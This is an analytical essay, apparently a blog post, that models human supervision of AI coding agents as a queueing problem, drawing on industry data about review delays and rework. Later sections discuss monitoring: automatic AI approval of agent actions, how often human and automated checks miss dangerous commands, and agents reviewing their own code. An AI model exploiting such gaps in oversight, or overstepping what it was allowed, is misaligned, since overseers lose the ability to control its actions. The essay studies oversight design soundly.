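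Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. If a session is one task and each intervention takes as long as before, the maximum rate at which agents sharing one operator can finish tasks rises by 64%, because it is inversely proportional to V, the number of interventions per task.

Jellyfish's data imply far more turns for each finished piece of work. The shortest 90% of turns produced an average of 0.016 merged pull requests each, or one for every 62 turns. The longest 0.1% produced 0.178 each, or one for every 5.6 turns. A merged pull request is a bigger unit than a session, and many turns are questions not meant to produce code, so 62 is not a good value of V for a well-defined task. But V clearly varies at least as much as run time does.

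### The missing review time

No laboratory has published S, although the software could easily record it. Until one does, only rough estimates are possible.

Reading speed gives an upper estimate of how long a person takes to review a run. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single user task, and an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute. Reading everything would take over 13 minutes, several times as long as the average run. With a two-minute run, the saturation point would be 1.15 agents, so even a second agent would spend most of its time waiting. People who run three or more agents at this pace must be skimming or reading only the result.

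Jellyfish's supervision figures give another rough estimate of the saturation point. In 91% of the turns below the 90th percentile of length, the person was active for more than 30% of the time. A share above 30% puts the saturation point below 3.3 agents. In 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, the person was active for 30% of the time or less. The measure can be wrong in either direction, because it misses silent reading and may count a few seconds of typing as a full minute.

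The table therefore shows how an agent's time divides up for several review times, calculated with the closed-queue formula and a two-minute run time.

| Mean review | Agents | Running | Under review | Waiting in line | Requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 24 |
| | 3 | 73% | 18% | 8% | 66 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 20 |
| | 3 | 53% | 26% | 21% | 47 |
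| 2 minutes | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 15 |
| | 3 | 31% | 31% | 38% | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 9 |
| | 3 | 13% | 33% | 54% | 12 |

A single agent never waits in line, so it loses time only while the operator is reading, typing or not paying attention. Most of Jellyfish's active minutes involved just one agent. With three agents, queueing becomes the larger loss once reviews take about two minutes.

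The table also assumes that the operator is always available. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An agent that needs its user for the next step can make no progress during the other 148 hours, which is 88% of the week. The user's absence probably delays such an agent much more than queueing does.

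### A tool that raised output by 63%

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to make several agents easier to supervise, and tested it on 16 developers at their own company. The tool plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a summary of each session, and has a dashboard on which an agent's card blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer. Each developer worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub's Copilot, and the researchers varied the order. Each app had six small programming tasks and a 20-minute limit.

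| | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets a minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the peak number of agents by 41%. At the same speed, 41% more agents could produce at most 41% more work, even if none of them ever waited, so each ticket must also have needed less agent time. By Little's law, dividing the peak number of agents by throughput gives roughly 8.5 agent-minutes per ticket without the tool and 7.3 with it, a fall of 14%. The peak overstates the average number of agents, so the 14% estimate is sound only if it does so by the same proportion in both conditions.

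The tool therefore seems to have changed N most. Some of the 14% gain probably came from developers noticing sooner when an agent's status changed. Before the experiment, 11 of the 16 developers said they missed such changes, and an earlier calculation suggested that late noticing matters most with two or three agents. Better planning could also have contributed, because two tickets in each app changed the same file and another depended on a previous one. At most four tickets could usefully run at once. The researchers didn't publish waiting times, so we can't separate these causes. Some of the gain may also be due to a five-minute video on supervising agents, which the developers watched before using ParallelPilot.

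Developers did almost no review, since they didn't have to read the code, manage pull requests or merge changes. At 0.445 tickets a minute, a developer has at most 2.2 minutes for each ticket, including the time to assign it. A five-minute review of every ticket would have limited the rate to 0.2 tickets a minute, lower than the rate without ParallelPilot. The dashboard helped people keep more agents running, but it did not significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents. It would add much less output for an operator who already spends the whole day reviewing.

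### Longer queues for review in 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happened to code review when companies adopted coding agents. They used Jellyfish's data to compare firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. In the August version of the paper, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the increase in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero.

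The version of 14 November covers 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these changes after adoption:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time until a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
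| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Finished work now seems to rise, but by less than half as much as the number of pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a wider gap among GitHub developers, whose commits rose by 180% and releases by 30% across three generations of AI tools.

These queues form in teams with many reviewers, and the items waiting are changes, not agents. A developer whose change is waiting for a colleague can give the agent another task, so the longer delays don't mean that agents stood idle. The queues are closer to the open queue of pull requests that Begeman described. In that example, pull requests rose by almost the same amount, 36%, and the time each stayed open grew sixfold because the team's capacity was fixed. In the real firms, time to approval grew by 56%. Chen and Stratton estimate that these firms shifted labour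 into review, raising it by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, so their capacity was not fixed.

Reviewers did 43.4% more work on 35.7% more pull requests, which is only about 6% more work per pull request, yet active review lasted 58.5% longer. Much of the extra time was probably spent waiting for the author to make changes or for the reviewer to check them.

Chen and Stratton blame both a shortage of review capacity and lower-quality drafts. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, stresses quality. Reviewers' requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, although the pull requests were no larger. More volume alone would lengthen the queue but would not give reviewers more to object to in each pull request.

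Poor drafts can also cause a shortage of review capacity. Suppose reviewers used to send back half of all changes once, for an average of 1.5 reviews per change, and now send back every change once, for an average of 2. With 35.7% more changes, the total number of reviews rises by 81%. More reviewers would shorten the line in either case, but better drafts would also reduce the number of reviews needed.

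Stricter rules are a third possibility. One engineer's company began requiring senior approval for all AI-written code after such code caused outages, the engineer told Chen and Stratton. A firm that does this would see slower reviews and more requests for changes even if the drafts were as good as before. The firms' bug reports did not change significantly, which could mean either that careful reviewers caught the extra faults or that the drafts had no extra faults.

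Some of these teams effectively had one operator. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so even a large team may have few people who can review a given change. A junior engineer said that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague reviewed them about once a week. With weekly reviews, the average change waits three and a half days, no matter how quickly an agent wrote it.

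*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 38% said reviews had slowed down since the arrival of AI, and 25% said they had sped up. A quarter said their organizations track no review metrics, so many of these answers are impressions. The 67% who said pull requests had grown larger also contradict the firms' data.

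*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 open-source developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster rather than slower, and also less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened in repositories without agents, so agents were probably not the cause. Adopting agents therefore doesn't always slow review, and the paying customers of an analytics company may be stricter reviewers than most.

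### A night with no person in the loop

Agents can spend most of their time waiting even when no person has to answer them. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. A manager agent approved the plans and merged the results, and two other AI models reviewed the code.

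| Activity | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the user interface | 292 | 33% |
| Checks and videos in the phone simulator | 287 | 33% |
| Model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for AI code review | 47 | 5% |
| Unit tests, builds and the manager | 30 | 3% |

An analysis agent sorted the transcripts by the start and end times of each command. When two commands overlapped, it assigned the time to the more demanding one. Blahunka expects about 10% of the time to be in the wrong category. Most of that error is time confused between interface tests and simulator checks, so their combined share of two thirds is fairly reliable.

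An infinitely fast model would have saved at most the 227 minutes, about a quarter of the night. The simulator was the scarce resource, so it takes the operator's place in the queueing formulas. An average feature took 80 minutes, 53 of them in the simulator, so the saturation point was 80 / 53, or 1.5 agents. A second agent sharing the simulator could have raised output by at most 53%. Blahunka instead gave each of two agents its own simulator, made several other changes, and got twice as many features from the next run.

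Review added more time than the 47 minutes of waiting. The two AI reviewers found 127 problems, about 36 of them real bugs, and the fixes took 289 minutes because agents had to test each feature again. A person who asks for small changes also makes the agent wait for the review and then run longer.

Jellyfish found similar causes in a small sample of very long runs. One agent had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change. Agents working on interfaces and data pipelines spent most of their long runs waiting for tests or data jobs to finish. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, also pointed to continuous integration in a June 2026 talk, along with verification, code review and security.

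In most of these records, run time includes time spent waiting for tests, so a long run doesn't prove that the model worked for a long time.

### Which wait is longer?

An operator can keep at most Z/S agents running on average, where Z is the length of a run and S is the length of a review. With twice that many agents, at least half are stopped on average. That means four agents if runs take two minutes and reviews take one. It would mean eight if each of Blahunka's 80-minute features had needed a 20-minute review from a person.

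Suppose an operator has three such agents, each with its own simulator, and is always available. By the closed-queue formula, interface tests and simulator work take up 48% of each agent's time, while the operator accounts for 27% and the model for 19%. Faster tests would save more time than faster reviews. If instead the three agents had two-minute runs and two-minute reviews, the operator would account for 69% of each agent's time, and faster tests would help very little.

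Agents spend most of their time waiting for people when runs are short compared with reviews, when one operator has many agents, or when the operator is away. Tests and builds take the most time on long tasks that need little human input. The model takes the most time only when the work needs little testing or review, as in short interactive turns that the operator answers within seconds.

The operator's absence can matter more than all of this. Blahunka's agents worked one at a time, so one question at midnight that only a person could answer would have stopped the whole night's work. The manager agent, which took 9 minutes in total, prevented that. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how Groth, the only person in the company, merged 662 pull requests on one product in five days. Ten-hour days spent only on reviewing would have allowed about four and a half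 minutes for each. Groth had other agents do the reviews, so most of the changes didn't have to wait for a person to read them.

Operators can find out which case they are in by recording, for each request, when the agent stopped, when they turned to it and when it started again. The time between the first two is the wait, and the time between the last two is the review time, which is missing from the published data.

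## Which changes raise throughput once the operator is the limit?

An operator who records those three times may find almost no idle time between requests. The agents can then finish at most 1 / (V × S) tasks per unit of time, which is 15 an hour if each task needs four one-minute requests. This limit rises only if tasks need fewer requests, requests take less time, or someone else handles some of them.

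### Comparing the remedies

In the example with 9-minute runs, a task takes 36 minutes of running and 4 minutes of the operator's time. The table shows the effect of each change on its own, with exponentially distributed run and review times. Halving the number of requests doubles the length of each run to 18 minutes, because the task still takes 36 minutes of running.

| Change | Ceiling, tasks an hour | Tasks an hour, starting with 10 agents | Tasks an hour, starting with 20 agents | Time per task, starting with 20 agents |
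|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 80 minutes |
| Half as many requests per task | 30 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 45 minutes |
| Reviews half as long | 30 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 45 minutes |
| Runs half as long | 15 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 80 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 160 minutes |
| Second operator, shared queue | 30 | 14.7 | 26.3 | 46 minutes |

With 20 agents, faster runs add no output and only lengthen the wait.

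Halving the number of requests has exactly the same effect as halving the review time per request, since both leave 36 minutes of running and 2 minutes of review per task. For the same reason, merging requests helps only if it reduces the total review time. If an agent saves up four one-minute questions and asks them together, the operator still spends 4 minutes, unless answering them together is faster, perhaps because the operator recalls the task once instead of four times.

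With ten agents, the operator still has some free time, and faster runs raise throughput almost as much as faster reviews. Checking the operator's utilization before choosing a remedy therefore makes sense.

*Bounds on Performance* works through a similar choice for a computer whose jobs each need 2 seconds of processor time, half a second on a slow disk and 3 seconds on a fast one. Doubling the processor's speed leaves the maximum throughput unchanged because the fast disk is the bottleneck. Adding a second fast disk raises the maximum by 50%. Moving some files from the fast disk to the slow one raises it by 46% and costs nothing. Passing some of an operator's requests to people or software with spare capacity can likewise raise throughput a lot.

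Halving the operator's review time can shift the bottleneck to another resource, just as the processor becomes the bottleneck after a computer gets a second disk. If every task also needs 3 minutes on a shared test server, cutting review from 4 minutes to 2 raises the ceiling from 15 tasks an hour to 20, the server's limit, rather than 30.

### A second operator

Suppose two operators are each busy for a share U of the time, in an open queue with exponential review times. If each has a separate line, the mean wait is S × U / (1 − U), as before. If they share one line, it is

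W = S × U² / (1 − U²).

If two operators share one line instead of keeping separate ones, the mean wait is multiplied by U / (1 + U), where U is utilization. This cuts it by more than half at any utilization below 100%. At 80% utilization and one-minute reviews, the mean wait falls from 4 minutes to 1.8.

With separate lines at this load, each operator is idle 20% of the time and has at least one request waiting 64% of the time. So about a quarter of the time, one operator is idle while a request waits for the other, which a shared line would prevent.

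Adding a second operator while keeping the workload the same helps even more, because it also halves the load on the first. Utilization drops from 80% to 40%, and the mean wait falls from 4 minutes to 11 seconds. In *Two workers are quadratically better than one*, Wayne calculated a more extreme case in which tasks arrive as fast as one worker can finish them. A hundred tasks wait a total of 1,310 time steps with one worker and 87 with two. The time to finish them all falls only from 200 steps to 129, because the second worker often has nothing to do.

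The gain from sharing operators can be smaller in a closed queue. If two operators with ten agents each combine them into one group of twenty, the mean wait falls from 2.0 minutes to 1.4 and throughput rises by 6%. The gain is limited because agents that restart sooner also stop again sooner. By comparison, adding a second operator to a group of ten agents cuts the mean wait from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

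These figures assume that both operators can review any agent's work equally fast. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. If sharing made every review take twice as long, two operators would have the same maximum throughput as one.

A second person also adds no capacity if both have to approve everything. Each spends 4 minutes on every task, so the ceiling stays at 15 an hour, and each request waits in two lines. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten, almost all of it waiting. By that rule, a 30-minute bug fix takes five hours once a colleague has to review it. The factor of ten comes from experience and has no theory or data behind it.

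### Agents that take up other tasks

A blocked agent could work on another task instead of waiting. Suppose eight agents share a pool of open tasks, and a blocked agent picks up any task that is ready to continue. A cap limits how many tasks can be open at once, including those waiting for review. With a cap of eight, the model is the ordinary closed queue.

| Cap on open tasks | Requests an hour | Mean wait for the operator |
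|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.7 | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 49.2 | 2.7 minutes |
| 16 | 51.2 | 3.9 minutes |
| None | 53.3 | 8.0 minutes |

Four spare tasks provide about 60% of the possible gain, and agents wait a third as long as they would without a cap. The gain comes entirely from using the operator's idle time. An operator with 20 agents has almost no idle time, so spare tasks add almost nothing.

A long backlog also creates work, because a waiting change may conflict with others merged before it. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. They then tried to merge both changes in one same-agent pair from each of 601 repositories. The text conflicted in 19.8% of these pairs, and in 41.7% of pairs by different agents.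 Changes that merge cleanly can still break the program together, so the true rates are higher.

If each pair of changes conflicts independently with probability 19.8%, a change has a 20% chance of a conflict with one other ahead of it, 48% with three and 67% with five. Conflicts probably cluster in a few busy files, which would make the last two figures too high. Even so, if half of all tasks needed one more review because of conflicts, V would rise from 4 to 4.5 and the ceiling would fall from 15 tasks an hour to 13.3. An operator without a cap can therefore have lower throughput than one who lets some agents wait.

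Smaller changes conflict less often. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging over 107,000 agent pull requests that were still open or had closed without a merge, and 27.67% had conflicts. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. These rates overstate how often agent pull requests conflict in general, because the dataset excludes merged pull requests.

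### What a shorter review costs

Halving S doubles the ceiling only if the reviews still work. Bartolucci and Vivo model what happens when they don't. In their model, an AI system drafts each piece of work, and a person spends a time r checking it. The chance that an error escapes is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr).

Here p₀ is the chance without any review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. The reviewer finds the most errors in the first minutes and fewer with each further minute.

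An escaped error comes back to the same people as rework. Let R₁ be the mean time that rework takes and R₂ the mean of that time squared. A task takes r of the reviewer's time if no error escapes, and r plus the rework if one does. The mean attention per task is therefore

m = r + p × R₁,

and the mean of its square is

q = r² + 2 × r × p × R₁ + p × R₂.

If λ tasks arrive per hour at random times, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait for a single reviewer:

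W = λ × q / (2 × (1 − λ × m)).

In the main example, doing a task by hand takes an hour, with little variation (q = 1.10). With an AI draft, the reviewer spends 30 minutes checking, and 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses. The reviewer spends an average of 51 minutes per task, which implies that rework takes 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. Most tasks take half an hour, but a few take several hours, so q rises to 1.63.

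AI drafts that lower the mean attention still lengthen the wait whenever

q(AI) / q(manual) > (1 − λ × m(AI)) / (1 − λ × m(manual)).

This follows from comparing the two waits. The left side is the increase in the mean square, here 1.48. The right side is the reviewer's free time with AI drafts relative to their free time without them.

| Tasks an hour | Free time with AI / without | Wait, manual | Wait, AI drafts |
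|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.48 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster work and slower queues the "variance wedge". AI drafts lengthen the wait when the reviewer has time to spare and shorten it when the reviewer would otherwise be close to overload. If all tasks are alike, the wait either rises or falls steadily as the share of AI drafts grows, so the wait is shortest when AI drafts all of them or none.

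In this example, AI drafts add at most about a minute to the total time at any arrival rate. At 0.5 tasks an hour, a task with an AI draft waits 9 minutes longer but then needs 9 minutes less attention, so the total is 93 minutes either way.

The model also adds the rework to the original review as one unbroken block of time. If the rework comes back much later as a separate request, the operator can handle other tasks in between. If we treat those returns as random arrivals, the mean wait per request at 0.5 tasks an hour is 33 minutes, the same as for manual work, although 15% of tasks wait twice. The wedge exists in principle, but a modest amount of rework may not make it noticeable.

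Shortening reviews has a larger effect. The example gives p for only one review time, 15% at 30 minutes. To match that value, we assume that half of all drafts contain an error, that 5% of drafts contain an error no review can find (p∞ = 5%), and that κ is 3.01 per hour.

| Review time | Errors that escape | Mean attention per task | Mean wait at 0.5 tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70 minutes | 123 minutes |
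| 15 minutes | 26% | 52 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 15% | 51 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 7% | 70 minutes | 66 minutes |

Halving the review from 30 minutes to 15 barely changes the mean attention each task takes from the operator, because the extra rework uses up the time saved, and it lengthens the wait by a third. With no review, each task takes more attention than doing it by hand. A log of review times alone would not show this, because the rework appears later as new bugs or goes to another team.

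### Why busy reviewers check less

Reviewers who see a warning sign, such as a missing calculation, can check that draft more carefully than the rest. Suppose the reviewer thinks a draft has a probability π of containing an error, and that an escaped error costs K. Let θ be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everyone in line. The best review time minimizes

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr).

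Setting the derivative to zero gives r = ln(κ × K × π / θ) / κ. If π is below θ / (κ × K), r is negative, and the best choice is not to review the draft at all. When the line is longer, each minute of checking delays more people. This raises θ, so the best choice is to skip more drafts and spend less time on the others.

Bartolucci and Vivo find θ by requiring it to match the delay that the resulting reviews cause. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens reviews and raises utilization from 50% to 62%. The threshold for reviewing rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error, which used to get a 31-minute review, now gets none.

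Some evidence suggests that reviewers behave like this. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months.

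The model predicts this pattern of longer waits and less checking, but the study didn't measure how busy the reviewers were or how good the code was. If the agents improved, less checking may have been right. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies based on this dataset, called AIDev, contradict each other about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and repositories they include. In data from the vendor Faros AI, quoted in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI.

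### When AI relieves an overloaded team

If tasks arrive faster than people can do them by hand, AI drafts can stop the backlog from growing only if

r + p × R₁ < the mean time to do the task by hand.

The inequality doesn't include the time the AI takes to write the draft. In the example, a task takes an average of 51 minutes of human time with an AI draft and 60 without one, so AI drafts help only a little. At 1.1 tasks an hour, doing everything manually would require 66 minutes of work every hour, so the team has to use AI for at least 61% of tasks to keep up. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the team falls behind even if it uses AI drafts for every task.

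The team can handle fewer than 1.2 tasks an hour when rework is counted. Counting only the 30-minute reviews would give an estimate of two.

### Automatic approval

Many requests are only for permission to run a command, and software can answer most of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have needed a person's approval. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three requests reached the user.

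A 240-fold drop in approval requests raises the ceiling by less than 240-fold, because approvals are usually the quickest requests. For the developer with five coding agents, removing all three two-minute stops from each task leaves the 14-minute review. That cuts V from 4 to 1 but raises the ceiling only from 3 tasks an hour to 4.3, and output with five agents from 2.4 to 2.8.

Published figures show a similar gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic approval than under the previous default. Yet *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an increase of only about 25% in pull requests among business customers who adopted it. Adopters may differ from other customers in other ways, but a modest gain is to be expected if people still review the finished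 work.

Whether automatic approval lets more errors through depends on how well people were checking before. Anthropic's users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and the company was testing its own product, so the gap may be narrower in real work. The decline within a session is still a reason to send people fewer requests.

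In the model, such approvals take some of the operator's time and leave p close to p₀. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that each dangerous action that gets through takes the operator 8 hours to repair. An operator who reviews each request for 10 seconds and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones spends about 35 seconds per request on average, mostly on later repairs. With an automatic check that misses 11%, the operator spends about 3 seconds per request. A careful one-minute review that catches 99% beats the automatic check only if a dangerous action takes more than about 170 hours to repair.

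Checking every step is still worthwhile for some actions. One engineer in Vorwerck's account still does this by hand when an agent touches production systems, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes. People reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so time spent reviewing plans is much more likely to change what the agent does than time spent reviewing permission requests.

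The useful measure of a check's safety is the share of dangerous actions that get past it. A high approval rate is no evidence of safety, because if dangerous requests are rare, a check could approve all of them and still agree with a careful person almost every time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) describes how a classifier can meet an overall coverage target of 90% while covering 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of real cases, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. The test cases differ, so these rates do not show which check is better.

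### AI reviewers

Software can also review the finished code, the task that takes most of the operator's time, but the evidence for this is less favorable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60–70% of AI review comments remained unresolved.

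An AI reviewer's comments take the operator time to read, even when they lead to no fix. In the example above, escaped errors added an average of 21 minutes of rework per task. A reviewer that caught half of them would save 10.5 minutes, but reading ten comments at a minute each would use up nearly all of that. The saving is larger if the agent that wrote the code deals with the comments before the operator sees the change.

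*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared outcomes for 3,109 pull requests. Developers merged 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed and abandoned 35%. Of those that only people had reviewed, they merged 68.4% and abandoned 22%. This suggests that a good deal of AI review goes into work that never ships. It doesn't show that AI review causes failure, since people may not bother to review changes that nobody wants.

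Adding an AI reviewer before a human one should reduce the errors that escape, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the two miss the same errors. If each catches 90% of errors independently, 1% escape both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% escape. apenwarr argues that factory inspectors also relax when they know another check follows. Missing the same errors is a particular risk when an agent checks its own work. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the same agent was both author and reviewer in 94% of the conversations in which AI reviewed agent-written code.
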